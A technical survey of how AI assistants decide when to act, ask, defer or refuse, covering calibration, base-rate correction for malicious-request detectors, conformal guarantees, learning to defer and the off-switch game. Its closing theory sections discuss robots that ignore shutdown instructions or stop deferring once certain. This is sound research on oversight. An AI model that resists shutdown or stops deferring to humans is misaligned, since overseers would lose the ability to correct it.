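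In the calendar example, $k$ and $t$ are both 0.9, so $V$ is zero. With $U$ equal to 1, the regret must lie between 0.01 and 0.05. If the assistant acts for everyone, it is wrong in 10% of cases, for an average loss of 0.10. If it acts only for the users with tidy calendars and asks the other half, the average loss is half the 0.1 loss from asking, or 0.05. The regret is the difference, 0.05. Further from the threshold, the same kind of mixture may be harmless. If half the cases scored 0.95 have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half have a true probability of 1, acting is at least as good as asking in all of them.

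Grouping loss therefore matters most for the borderline cases that a gate is meant to handle. In the hate-speech experiments, estimates of grouping regret explained about half of the variation in how much further training improved on recalibration alone, while ECE and the usual accuracy measures explained at most a tenth. Reducing grouping loss requires more information about each case, such as whether the calendar has overlaps. When the goal is unclear, the assistant can get that information by asking the user.

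### Calibration for a given set of decisions

ECE for a classifier with several labels usually measures calibration only for the top label. Suppose a user says "clear my afternoon", which could mean cancelling the meetings, declining new invitations or muting notifications. If the assistant gives cancelling a probability of 0.7, a check of the top label shows whether cancelling is right 70% of the time. It does not show how the remaining 30% is split between the other two meanings. That split matters because cancelling is a much worse mistake if the user wanted notifications muted than if they wanted new invitations declined.

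Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define calibration by the decisions that people will base on the predictions. Take a set of loss functions $\ell$ and a set of decision rules $\delta$, each of which turns a prediction $\hat p$ into an action. The predictions are *decision calibrated* for those sets if every combination satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\hat Y,\delta(\hat p))\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(Y,\delta(\hat p))\bigr]$$

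Here $Y$ is the real outcome and $\hat Y$ is an imaginary one drawn from the predicted probabilities. The equation requires the loss calculated from the predictions alone to match the actual loss. Two guarantees follow when the decision rules are the best responses to the losses in the set. A gate that chooses the action with the lowest predicted loss does at least as well, on average, as with any other rule in the set. The developer also knows the average loss in advance, which helps when the true outcomes are never observed.

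Zhao and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration of the top label is the special case in which a correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and "I don't know" has some fixed loss. Top-label calibration is therefore enough for Chow's rule at any abstention loss, but not for "clear my afternoon", where different mistakes have different losses. Calibrating every combination of probabilities would cover all losses, but checking this calibration can take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of labels.

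A gate chooses among a few actions, such as proceeding, asking, giving limited help and refusing. Zhao and colleagues give a recalibration method whose data needs grow much more slowly when the number of actions is limited, and it improved decisions on images of skin lesions and everyday objects. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) later showed that decision calibration can take too much computation when there are many labels, even with only two actions. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the equation holds on average over the whole population, and only for rules that depend on the prediction alone, so two groups with the same prediction can still differ, as in the calendar example.

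### When the intent is rare

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 95% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. Among a million requests, it flags 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, are right. For half the flags to be right, the detector could flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless requests.

Common measures of detector quality do not show this. AUROC, for example, does not depend on how rare positives are, because it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold that catches 80% of attacks, 7.6% of its alerts were correct when 2% of cases were attacks. If 0.1% of cases were attacks, 0.4% of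 its alerts would be correct.

The kind of harmless run mattered as much as the rarity of attacks. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that resemble attacks. With attacks at 2% of runs, about 12% of its alerts would be correct if all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 4% if all were hard negatives. Likewise, a phone gate tested against recipe requests could do much worse on requests from people who have forgotten their own passcodes.

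A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on, as with the 1,000 phone requests. Here the detector flags about 105 harmless requests for each malicious one, so refusing every flagged request is worthwhile if helping a malicious user does more than 105 times as much harm as helping an honest one does good. If the gate triggers a question instead of a refusal, honest users lose less, so acting on the flag is worthwhile at a lower ratio of harm to good, as long as the answer would stop a malicious user.

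Developers rarely know the base rate well. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict unethical behaviour, assumes that about 8% of real user queries are malicious, and in its example 44% of flags are right. That 8% base rate is 800 times the rate in the example of a million requests, and at 8% the detector in that example would be right in 89% of its flags. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision, the share of flags that are right, over a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases.

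### Correcting a score for a new base rate

Developers often train detectors on equal numbers of malicious and harmless examples, because a random sample would contain almost no malicious ones. The scores then reflect a world in which half of all requests are malicious. Bayes' theorem gives the correction, which is simplest in odds, the probability of malice divided by the probability of its absence. If $\pi_0$ is the base rate in training and $\pi$ the base rate in use,

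$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Balanced training data have odds of 1 to 1, and a base rate of 1 in 10,000 has odds of 1 to 9,999. This gives corrected odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. The next table shows how the detector's flags and this score depend on the base rate.

| Malicious share of requests | Flags that are right (95% caught, 1% false alarms) | Meaning of a score of 0.9 from balanced training |
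|---|---|---|
| 8% | 89% | 44% |
| 1% | 49% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 0.89% |
| 0.01% | 0.94% | 0.09% |

The correction moves the threshold on the raw score close to 1. If helping a thief is 20 times as bad as refusing an owner, the gate should hold back a request when the probability of theft is above 1 in 21. The raw score must then be above 0.998 at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, or above 0.980 at 1 in 1,000. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) conclude that a medical classifier needs to be calibrated only at the threshold if the base rate is certain, but over a corresponding band of scores if the base rate could lie anywhere in a range. Here that band runs from 0.980 to 0.998.

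Elkan's proof of the correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, so malicious requests must look the same in use as they did in training, and so must harmless ones. Clumsy and careful thieves may phrase their requests differently, so if careful thieves become more common, the correction will be wrong even with the right base rate.

When the base rate is unknown, a developer can estimate it from unlabelled cases. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, describes a method that starts from the training base rate, corrects every score, takes the average of the corrected scores as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They trained a network on balanced artificial data and applied it to test sets in which 10% of cases were positive. The method estimated 14.7% on average, and correcting the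 scores with its estimates raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true rate. An error of a few percentage points reduced accuracy only slightly in this test, but it would be hundreds of times larger than a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Temperature scaling

Neural networks often give scores that are too extreme. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that a small older image classifier's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while a much deeper one was more accurate but far too confident. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found overconfidence in guard models too.

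*Temperature scaling* corrects this with a single number, the temperature $T$. It changes the probability $p_i$ of each label to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. For a yes-or-no question, $T=2$ replaces the odds with their square root, so a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.99 becomes 0.91. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the highest likelihood to the correct labels in a fresh set of examples.

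*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that temperature scaling is popular because it never changes which label is most probable, so accuracy stays the same, and because it fits only one number, so it is unlikely to overfit. The paper also explains that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the fresh examples, the best temperature is zero, which gives every predicted label a probability of 1. This can easily happen by luck when there are few examples. A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

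Temperature scaling cannot correct for a changed base rate, because it always leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5. It also cannot separate cases with identical scores, so that part of the grouping loss remains. Finally, it fits one temperature to all the examples, few of which may lie near an extreme threshold. Suppose the phone detector's scores near 0.998 need a temperature of 2, but the developer does not adjust them. After correcting for the base rate, the developer estimates a 4.8% chance that a request at that score comes from a thief, when the real chance is 0.22%.

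More flexible methods can fit the tail separately. Isotonic regression, for example, maps scores to probabilities using a step function that never falls as the score rises. In the hate-speech experiments, it improved decisions more than the other recalibration methods and took the least computing time. Rossellini and colleagues prove that it keeps their cutoff calibration error small given enough data. They also construct a case in which Platt scaling, which fits a slope and a shift to the log-odds, fails to do so however much data it has.

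### How many labelled cases the tail needs

A developer can check a threshold directly by labelling cases on which the gate would act and counting the errors. If the true error rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-r)^n$. To support "the error rate is under $r$" with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

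Supporting a claim that the error rate is under 1% takes about 300 cases without an error, and supporting a claim that it is under 0.1% takes about 3,000. If there is one error, the numbers rise to about 470 and 4,700.

All of these cases must come from the region the claim covers. If 1 request in 100 scores above the threshold, finding 300 of them means collecting about 30,000 requests. Testing how many thieves the gate misses is harder still. If 1 request in 10,000 comes from a thief, a random sample would need about 3 million requests to include 300 thieves. Developers can write malicious test requests instead, but the result then applies only to the requests they thought of.

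The calculation also assumes that the developer chose the threshold before looking at the labels. If a developer tries fifty thresholds on the same 300 cases and keeps one that produced no errors, that result may be due to chance.

### Certifying the threshold instead of the probability

Some methods guarantee the gate's overall performance without relying on accurate probabilities. The threshold search in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* gives a *selective guarantee*, a limit on the error rate among answered cases that holds with a stated confidence. The search accounts for the number of thresholds it tries, which guards against choosing one that performed well only by chance.

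*Conformal prediction* returns a list of possible labels instead of a single one. Suppose a developer has 99 calendar requests and knows which meeting each user meant. For each request, the developer subtracts the probability the classifier gave that meeting from 1, then sorts the 99 results. If the 90th smallest is 0.85, then for each new request the assistant lists every meeting with a probability of at least 0.15. The new request's result is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the order, so the list includes the intended meeting with a probability of at least 90%. This is true even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier will produce long lists.

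An assistant could act when the list has one entry and ask when it has more. Researchers have tried this with classifiers of user goals. But the 90% is an average over all requests, and the rate can be lower for those on which the assistant acts. If 600 of 1,000 requests produce one-entry lists and all 100 misses fall among them, the assistant would be wrong in 17% of its actions, even though the longer lists for the other 400 always include the right meeting. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of 99 requests, and the true rate for any one set typically differs from it by about three percentage points.

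*Conformal risk control* extends the method to other losses, provided that the loss can only fall as the gate becomes more cautious. For a loss between 0 and 1, the developer chooses the lowest threshold $\lambda$ at which

$$\frac{n\,\hat R(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the average loss on $n$ labelled cases and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable average. The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next case.

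In the ten calendar requests from the earlier table, let the loss be 1 for a wrong cancellation and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 20%, the gate can make one error, since (1+1)/11 is 18%, so it acts on every score above 0.64. This guarantees that, on average, at most 20% of all requests end in a wrong cancellation. Requests on which the assistant asks have a loss of 0, so the error rate among its actions can exceed 20%. This form of risk control cannot limit that rate, because the rate can rise as the threshold rises, as it did between 0.7 and 0.8 in the table.

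| Method | What it limits | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|
| Selective guarantee | Error rate among the cases the gate acts on | Holds with a stated confidence for the chosen threshold |
| Conformal prediction | How often the list misses the true label | Average over new cases and labelled samples |
| Conformal risk control | Average loss over all cases, including abstentions | Average over new cases and labelled samples |

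These guarantees still require data. To limit wrong actions to 0.1% of requests, conformal risk control needs at least 999 labelled cases before the gate can act on any request. The sample-size rule needs 3,000 because its guarantee is stronger. It holds with 95% confidence for the sample at hand, while conformal risk control limits only the average rate of wrong actions over possible samples.

### Whom the guarantee covers

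Conformal methods assume that the labelled cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent random draws from one unchanging population meet this condition, and selective guarantees assume that the cases are such draws.

The guarantee is a limit on an average, so it does not cover a particular user. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that guarantees for individuals are impossible in general, so researchers look for guarantees for groups instead.

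A limit on the overall error rate also doesn't protect a particular group of users unless the developer calibrates for that group separately. Suppose 90% of users write in a dialect that the gate gets wrong 0.5% of the time, and 10% write in one that it gets wrong 5.5% of the time. The overall error rate is 1.0%, which meets a 1% limit even though the smaller group's error rate is eleven times higher than the larger group's.

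The guarantee may later fail if the requests change. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier for two equally common classes needs correcting when one of them makes up 80% of cases. If only the base rates have changed and the developer can estimate them, the correction can approximately restore the guarantee. If users phrase requests in new ways or the calendar gains new features, the developer needs new labels.

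Some users will change their requests because of the gate. A thief who is refused can reword the message until one version passes, and the tenth version is not a random draw from the requests the developer labelled. The labels can also be uncertain. For locked phones, they usually come from annotators who read the same message the gate receives, so a 1% error limit restricts how often the gate disagrees with annotators who may not know whose phone it was.

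## Theory: when to hand the decision to the user, a reviewer or another model

Chow's rule does not account for what happens after an abstention. An assistant often passes the decision to someone else, who may also get it wrong. *Learning to defer* includes this second decision-maker in the calculation. Researchers call this decision-maker the *expert*, even if it is an ordinary user or another program.

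Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out the version that much later work builds on. A classifier picks a label, and a second function, the rejector, decides whether the classifier or the expert gives the answer. A wrong answer from either loses 1, and consulting the expert loses a further $c(x)$, which can vary from case to case. If $M$ is the expert's answer and $Y$ the true label, the system should defer when

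$$P(M=Y\mid x)-c(x)\;\ge\;\max_y P(Y=y\mid x)$$

The left side is the expert's chance of being right minus the penalty for asking, and the right side is the chance that the classifier's best guess is right. If the expert never errs, this is Chow's rule.

With several experts, the system compares all of them and chooses the highest net value. Here are some invented figures for "cancel my three o'clock":

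| Who decides | Chance of being right | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own classifier | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| The user | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| A larger model | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| A human reviewer | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

The assistant should ask the user. But if the user is driving and the penalty for asking a question rises to 0.20, the net value of asking the user falls to 0.78 and the larger model becomes the best choice. The reviewer does little better than the classifier because both have only the message and the calendar.

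### Training the deferral rule

Training the classifier first and then estimating when the expert would do better can fail, as an example from Mozannar and Sontag shows. The cases fall into two groups, and the classifier can only separate labels with a straight line. The expert is perfect on the larger group, whose labels no straight line can separate. A classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and probably fits neither. If the developer trains it together with the rejector, which decides when to defer, it can leave the larger group to the expert and do well on the smaller one.

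Training cannot easily minimise the number of errors directly, so it uses a *surrogate loss*, a smoother function chosen to have the same best solution. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as an extra label, written $\perp$. The network converts its scores into shares $p$ that add up to 1 over all the labels, including this one. For a training case with true label $y$ and expert answer $m$, the loss is

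$$L=-\log p_y-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\perp$$

The first term falls as the true label's share rises. The second counts only when the expert was right, and falls as the share for deferring rises. If $a$ is the expert's true chance of being right on a case, the loss is lowest when

$$p_y=\frac{P(Y=y\mid x)}{1+a},\qquad p_\perp=\frac{a}{1+a}$$

All the shares have the same denominator, so choosing the largest one follows the optimal rule when consulting the expert has no cost. With the calendar figures, deferring has a share of 0.98/1.98, or 0.49, and the most likely meeting has a share of 0.80/1.98, or 0.40. Mozannar and Sontag note that their analysis can also include a cost for consulting the expert.

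### How accurate is the expert?

The share for deferring, $p_\perp$, gives an estimate of the expert's accuracy, $a=p_\perp/(1-p_\perp)$. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, note that this estimate has no upper limit. A share of 0.6 would mean that the expert is right 150% of the time. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 pictures with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five of the ten categories and 20% on the rest. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test pictures.

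The system can still defer correctly in such cases, because its choice depends only on which share is largest. But a developer who wants to subtract a new penalty, such as one for interrupting a driver, needs a real probability. Verma and Nalisnick therefore train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label and another to predict whether the expert will be right. This "one-vs-all" method always gives an estimate between 0 and 1. Its expected calibration error for the expert's accuracy was 3.01%, compared with 7.58% for the original method with estimates above 1 cut to 1. Its decisions were about as accurate as the original method's, or more accurate.

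With several experts, the original method also makes each expert's estimated accuracy depend on the shares of all the others, which causes errors. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, simulated four experts, one of whom always guessed at random. As the other three became more accurate, the calibration error for the guesser rose almost in step, because their accuracy led the system to overestimate the guesser's. The one-vs-all method did not have this problem.

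Better calibration did not always produce better decisions. In another simulation, Verma and colleagues increased the number of experts from 4 to 20. One-vs-all's calibration error stayed at about 2%, while the original method's was about 4.5%. With 20 experts, however, the original method made more accurate decisions.

### Recent theory: finished models, changing experts

Developers of assistants usually start from a finished language model and add a gate afterwards. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) study this two-stage setting, where training only determines which expert gets each case, and the finished model counts as one of the experts. They also study the one-stage setting, where training fits the classifier and the deferral rule together. Earlier loss functions for several experts did not guarantee that training would find a perfect rule when the chosen class of models contained one. Mao,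 Mohri and Zhong give loss functions that do, under some conditions.

These methods assume a fixed group of experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows experts to come and go and their accuracy to change. After each case, the system learns only whether the option it chose was right, so it sometimes chooses at random to keep learning about the others. Under assumptions about the form of the model, the system's extra loss over the best fixed rule, totalled over $T$ cases, grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. The bound on the average extra loss per case therefore falls tenfold when the number of cases grows a thousandfold.

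People also tire during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) replaces the expert's accuracy in the optimal rule with the accuracy at time $t$. The system learns how accuracy usually changes over a session and updates its estimate from the expert's recent results. The researchers simulated experts on CIFAR-10 whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. For an annotator whose accuracy dropped sharply late in the session, the system was right on 93.7% of pictures, compared with 90.4% for a system that ignored time. For the steadiest annotator, the gain was only 0.9 percentage points. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

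Most of the gain came from knowing the expert's usual pattern. Withholding the expert's recent results lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, but those results mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern. The system receives results only for cases it defers, so if it stops consulting a tired reviewer, it can't detect when the reviewer has recovered.

### What the user can settle

Users can usually answer questions about their goal, but the calendar example uses 98% rather than 100% because some may misread the question or have had no particular meeting in mind.

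Questions about authorisation work differently, because the user's answer can create the permission. The user may never have considered letting the assistant erase the photos on the phone until it asks. If the user understands the question and says yes, the assistant has permission from then on. But the user may approve without understanding what will happen, so the wording of the question matters more than the user's past accuracy.

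### A user with a reason to lie

Suppose 10,000 people ask how to get into a locked phone, and 100 of them have a harmful purpose. The assistant asks each of them whether the phone is theirs. All 9,900 honest users say yes, and so do 95 of the 100 malicious ones. Of the 9,995 people who say yes, 95 are malicious, so a yes lowers the estimated probability of a harmful purpose only from 1% to 0.95%.

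Accuracy is a misleading measure of these users as experts, because every false answer comes from someone the gate is meant to stop. Their answers are true in 9,905 of 10,000 cases, or 99.05%, slightly better than the 99% that the assistant would get by assuming everyone is honest. If helping a malicious user is 20 times as bad as refusing an honest one, turning away the five who admit their purpose prevents 100 units of harm, or 0.01 per person asked. The question isn't worth asking if it bothers each user more than that.

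Even that small benefit may not last. If a "yes" always gets help, the remaining five thieves will learn to say yes too. A tired reviewer's accuracy also changes over time, but not because the reviewer is trying to get help. A system trained on answers users gave before those answers decided who got help would overestimate how truthful users are afterward.

A check works better if a false answer is harder to give than a true one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users are malicious, and the assistant asks for a proof of purchase that 90% of honest users and 10% of malicious ones can produce. Among those who pass, the probability of a harmful purpose falls from 1% to 0.11%. But 990 honest users fail along with 90 malicious ones, so 11 out of 12 of those who fail are honest. Deciding how to treat them involves the same trade-off as deciding how to treat users flagged by a classifier.

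### A reviewer with limited time

A human reviewer has less reason to lie than a malicious user does, but often knows little more than the assistant. Mozannar and Sontag allow the expert to have information that the classifier lacks. A reviewer who can see an account's history may be able to judge a purpose that is unclear from a single message, but one who sees only the message may just add delay.

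*The Oversight Game* (2025) separates deciding when to apply human oversight, given limited capacity, from working out what the human wants. Applying the optimal deferral rule to each case separately may send a reviewer 500 cases on a day when there is time for 50. The reviewer should then get the 50 where a review is expected to prevent the most harm. Suppose the reviewer is right 90% of the time. A review raises the chance of a correct decision by 30 percentage points on a request where the assistant is 60% sure, and by 5 points on one where it is 85% sure. The first request should take priority if mistakes on both are equally bad, but the second should take priority if a mistake there is ten times as bad.

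Limited time also affects how well the reviewer works. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists correctly cleared fewer healthy patients late in the morning than earlier. If a gate sends the reviewer more cases whenever the reviewer does well, the extra work may reduce the reviewer's accuracy.

### A weaker model that can do less harm

Deferral between models usually means passing a hard case to a better model. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) describes sending uncertain cases to larger, more accurate models and using smaller ones to save computing time. Some deployed assistants instead send flagged requests to a weaker model because it can do less harm. The standard loss includes only wrong answers and a penalty for consulting the expert. If the weaker model is right less often and carries the same penalty,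 the optimal rule never defers to it.

Assigning a value to each outcome, as Horvitz did, solves this. Let $p$ be the probability of a harmful purpose. Suppose the strong model's help is worth 1 to an honest user and does 20 units of harm when a malicious user gets it. The weaker model's help is worth 0.7 and does 2 units of harm, while refusing is worth 0 in both cases. The expected values are

- strong model: $1-21p$
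- weaker model: $0.7-2.7p$
- refusal: $0$

The strong model should answer when $p$ is below about 1.6%, the weaker model when it is between 1.6% and 26%, and neither when it is higher. A flagged phone request, with $p$ of about 8%, would go to the weaker model. Without the weaker model, the assistant would refuse whenever $p$ is above 4.8%.

The two-stage loss of Mao and colleagues could represent this, because each expert's cost can depend on the case and its true label. Researchers usually set that cost to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. To use the loss for fallback, a developer would have to estimate how much harm each model's answer could do, which the models' accuracy doesn't measure.

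### The off-switch game

Learning to defer relies on a record of how often the expert was right. An argument from AI safety research reaches a similar conclusion without such a record. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise what is good for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

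Let $U$ be the action's value to the human, with switching off worth 0. A rational human who knows $U$ allows the action only when it isn't negative. Waiting is then worth the average of $\max(U,0)$, and the robot can never do better by deciding alone:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

Suppose an assistant is about to delete some old files. It estimates a 90% chance that the user wants them gone and a 10% chance that the user still needs them. Deleting them is worth 1 in the first case and −5 in the second, so deleting them at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. Waiting for the user's decision has an expected value of 0.9, because the user will allow the deletion only if they want the files gone.

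The result depends on the user choosing well. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting is worth $0.9(1-\varepsilon)-0.5\varepsilon$, which beats deleting at once if $\varepsilon$ is below 36%. If the assistant is 99% sure the user wants the files gone, waiting is better only if the user errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows where to go, and the toddler can't judge whether to stop it, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

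For a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they derive the advantage of waiting over the best alternative:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

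An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but it would be of little use if the designer made it very uncertain. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, which is close to the calibration that a threshold needs.

### Replies to the off-switch game

Later work examined what happens when the assumptions fail. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to other beliefs and other kinds of irrationality. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the robot a message about their preferences. A robot facing a fully rational human never disables its off switch, but if the human is only partly rational, this holds only when the robot is uncertain.

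A robot may also be wrong about what the human could possibly want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a programming error gives the robot a 10% chance of getting the sign of a reward wrong. In half of those cases, the robot ignores an instruction to shut down, at a loss of 50. This happens in 5% of games, so the expected loss is 2.5 per game, more than the 2 units that the human can gain at best. If the developer hard-codes obedience to the shutdown instruction, the human can expect to gain 0.9, unless the robot can avoid situations where the human can give the instruction. This supports treating permission as a fixed requirement, as *Proactive Service Agents* does.

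A system may also stop deferring as it learns. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses this objection, which came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group. A commenter on the post *cirl corrigibility is fragile* explains that once a system has learned everything it can, it may have no uncertainty left and so no reason to defer. This may be harmless if it has learned the person's preferences correctly, but if it is wrongly certain that someone loves vanilla ice cream, it may dismiss a request for chocolate as a mistake. A threshold gate has the same weakness, since it stops asking once its estimate is high enough. Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) adds that an AI agent might not value learning at all, or might doubt that deferring would reveal the person's actual preferences.

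The human may also lack information that the assistant has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a user wants to delete files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

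| User's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, for an average value of (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs code for 1.0 immediately and waits only when the code is for 2.0, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. But if the assistant can tell the user which version the code is for, the user can make every decision correctly, and the average rises to 2. An approval request should therefore include whatever the user needs to know to answer it.

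Garber and colleagues also note that the game assumes asking does not reduce the payoff and that the human and the robot have the same payoff. Both assumptions matter for assistants. Earlier work by Freedman and Gleave showed that the original result needs the first. The second can fail in the phone case, because the person deciding whether the assistant may continue could be the thief, who would allow every step, while the owner has no access to the switch. The game therefore supports asking about goals and authorisation, but it gives no reason to defer to a user whose purpose is in doubt.

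### What counts as the right answer

Mozannar and Sontag's method learns from examples that each contain a case, its true label and the expert's decision. Dang and colleagues' system needs less feedback, but it must still find out whether the option it chose was right. They assume that the true labels follow a fixed relationship to the cases, because an expert's reliability means little without "a consistent source of truth".

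When the label is the user's goal, developers can sometimes infer it from what the user does next, as LookOut did. But a user who does nothing may be satisfied or may not have noticed, so counting inaction as success makes the assistant look more accurate than it is. If developers instead use the user's answer as the label, the user is both the expert and the source of the correct answer, so the expert always appears to be right in the data, even if some users misread the question.

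When a reviewer judges a user's purpose and sees no more than the annotators did, the reviewer's measured accuracy can be higher than their true accuracy. If both judge every phone request harmless, the reviewer's measured accuracy is 100%, even if 1% of the requests come from thieves. A deferral rule trained on these labels learns when reviewers agree with annotators, so it would defer to the reviewer most readily where both make the same mistake.

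Authorisation is easier to record because an assistant can save each permission request and its answer, but those records cover only the steps it asked about. If it goes ahead without asking, the lack of a complaint does not show that the user would have agreed.

A developer could fill some of these gaps by having the assistant ask in a small random share of the cases where it would normally act, much as Dang and colleagues' system sometimes chooses at random. This would show how often the assistant misjudges goals and permissions when it is confident. Asking about purpose would do little to distinguish honest users from thieves, because both would mostly give the same answer.

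## Experiments with classifiers that label the user's goal

The oldest direct tests of these thresholds come from telephone and chat systems that can do only a fixed set of tasks. The system matches each request to a goal on its list, which researchers call an intent, and rejects the request if the score is too low. Users in these tests had no reason to hide what they wanted, and researchers could usually determine the user's actual goal from a transcript or annotators.

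In a spoken system, the score also reflects how well the system recognized the words. Developers often set one rejection threshold for the whole conversation by rule of thumb. In *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) instead used recorded conversations to estimate how much each kind of error mattered. Their system, RoomLine, which booked conference rooms, held 449 conversations with 46 people and rejected anything that scored below 0.3.

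They fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a booking succeeded, using the average numbers of correct and incorrect pieces of information the system accepted per turn. The regression gave correct and incorrect pieces separate weights for each of three types of question. They then simulated other thresholds on the recordings and kept the one with the highest weighted total.

| RoomLine's question | Weight of a correct piece | Weight of an incorrect piece | Best threshold |
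|---|---|---|---|
| Open ("How may I help you?") | +0.58 | −0.37 | 0 |
| Yes or no | +3.39 | −0.62 | 0 (up to 0.6 made little difference) |
| Other, such as a start time | +2.53 | −3.56 | 0.61 |

The regression predicted that these thresholds would raise the success rate from 83% to 87%. This projection is based on old recordings, and people might have behaved differently with the new thresholds. The weights are also rough because there were only 449 conversations, and the data are consistent with errors after an open question doing no harm.

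If a rejection has zero value whether or not the system understood the reply, Horvitz's formula gives a threshold of 3.56/(3.56 + 2.53), or 0.58, for questions like the start time. This is close to the 0.61 that the search found. For open questions the formula gives 0.39, but the best threshold was 0, probably because RoomLine's scores were badly calibrated there. Choosing the threshold from outcomes compensated for the bad scores but did not correct them. RoomLine's developers had trained the scoring on earlier calls, in which long utterances were usually requests that the system could not handle. In the experiment, people gave long answers that the system mostly understood, and it wrongly rejected 17% of replies to open questions, compared with about 2% of other replies.

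### Requests that fit no goal on the list

A classifier that must choose among 150 goals will assign one of them to any sentence, including a request for something the system cannot do. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduces CLINC150, a dataset for testing whether classifiers detect such *out-of-scope* requests. Crowd workers wrote 22,500 requests covering 150 goals in ten areas such as banking and travel, and 1,200 requests that matched none of those goals, such as "how are my sports teams doing". About 31% of the requests that workers intended to be out of scope actually matched one of the 150 goals.

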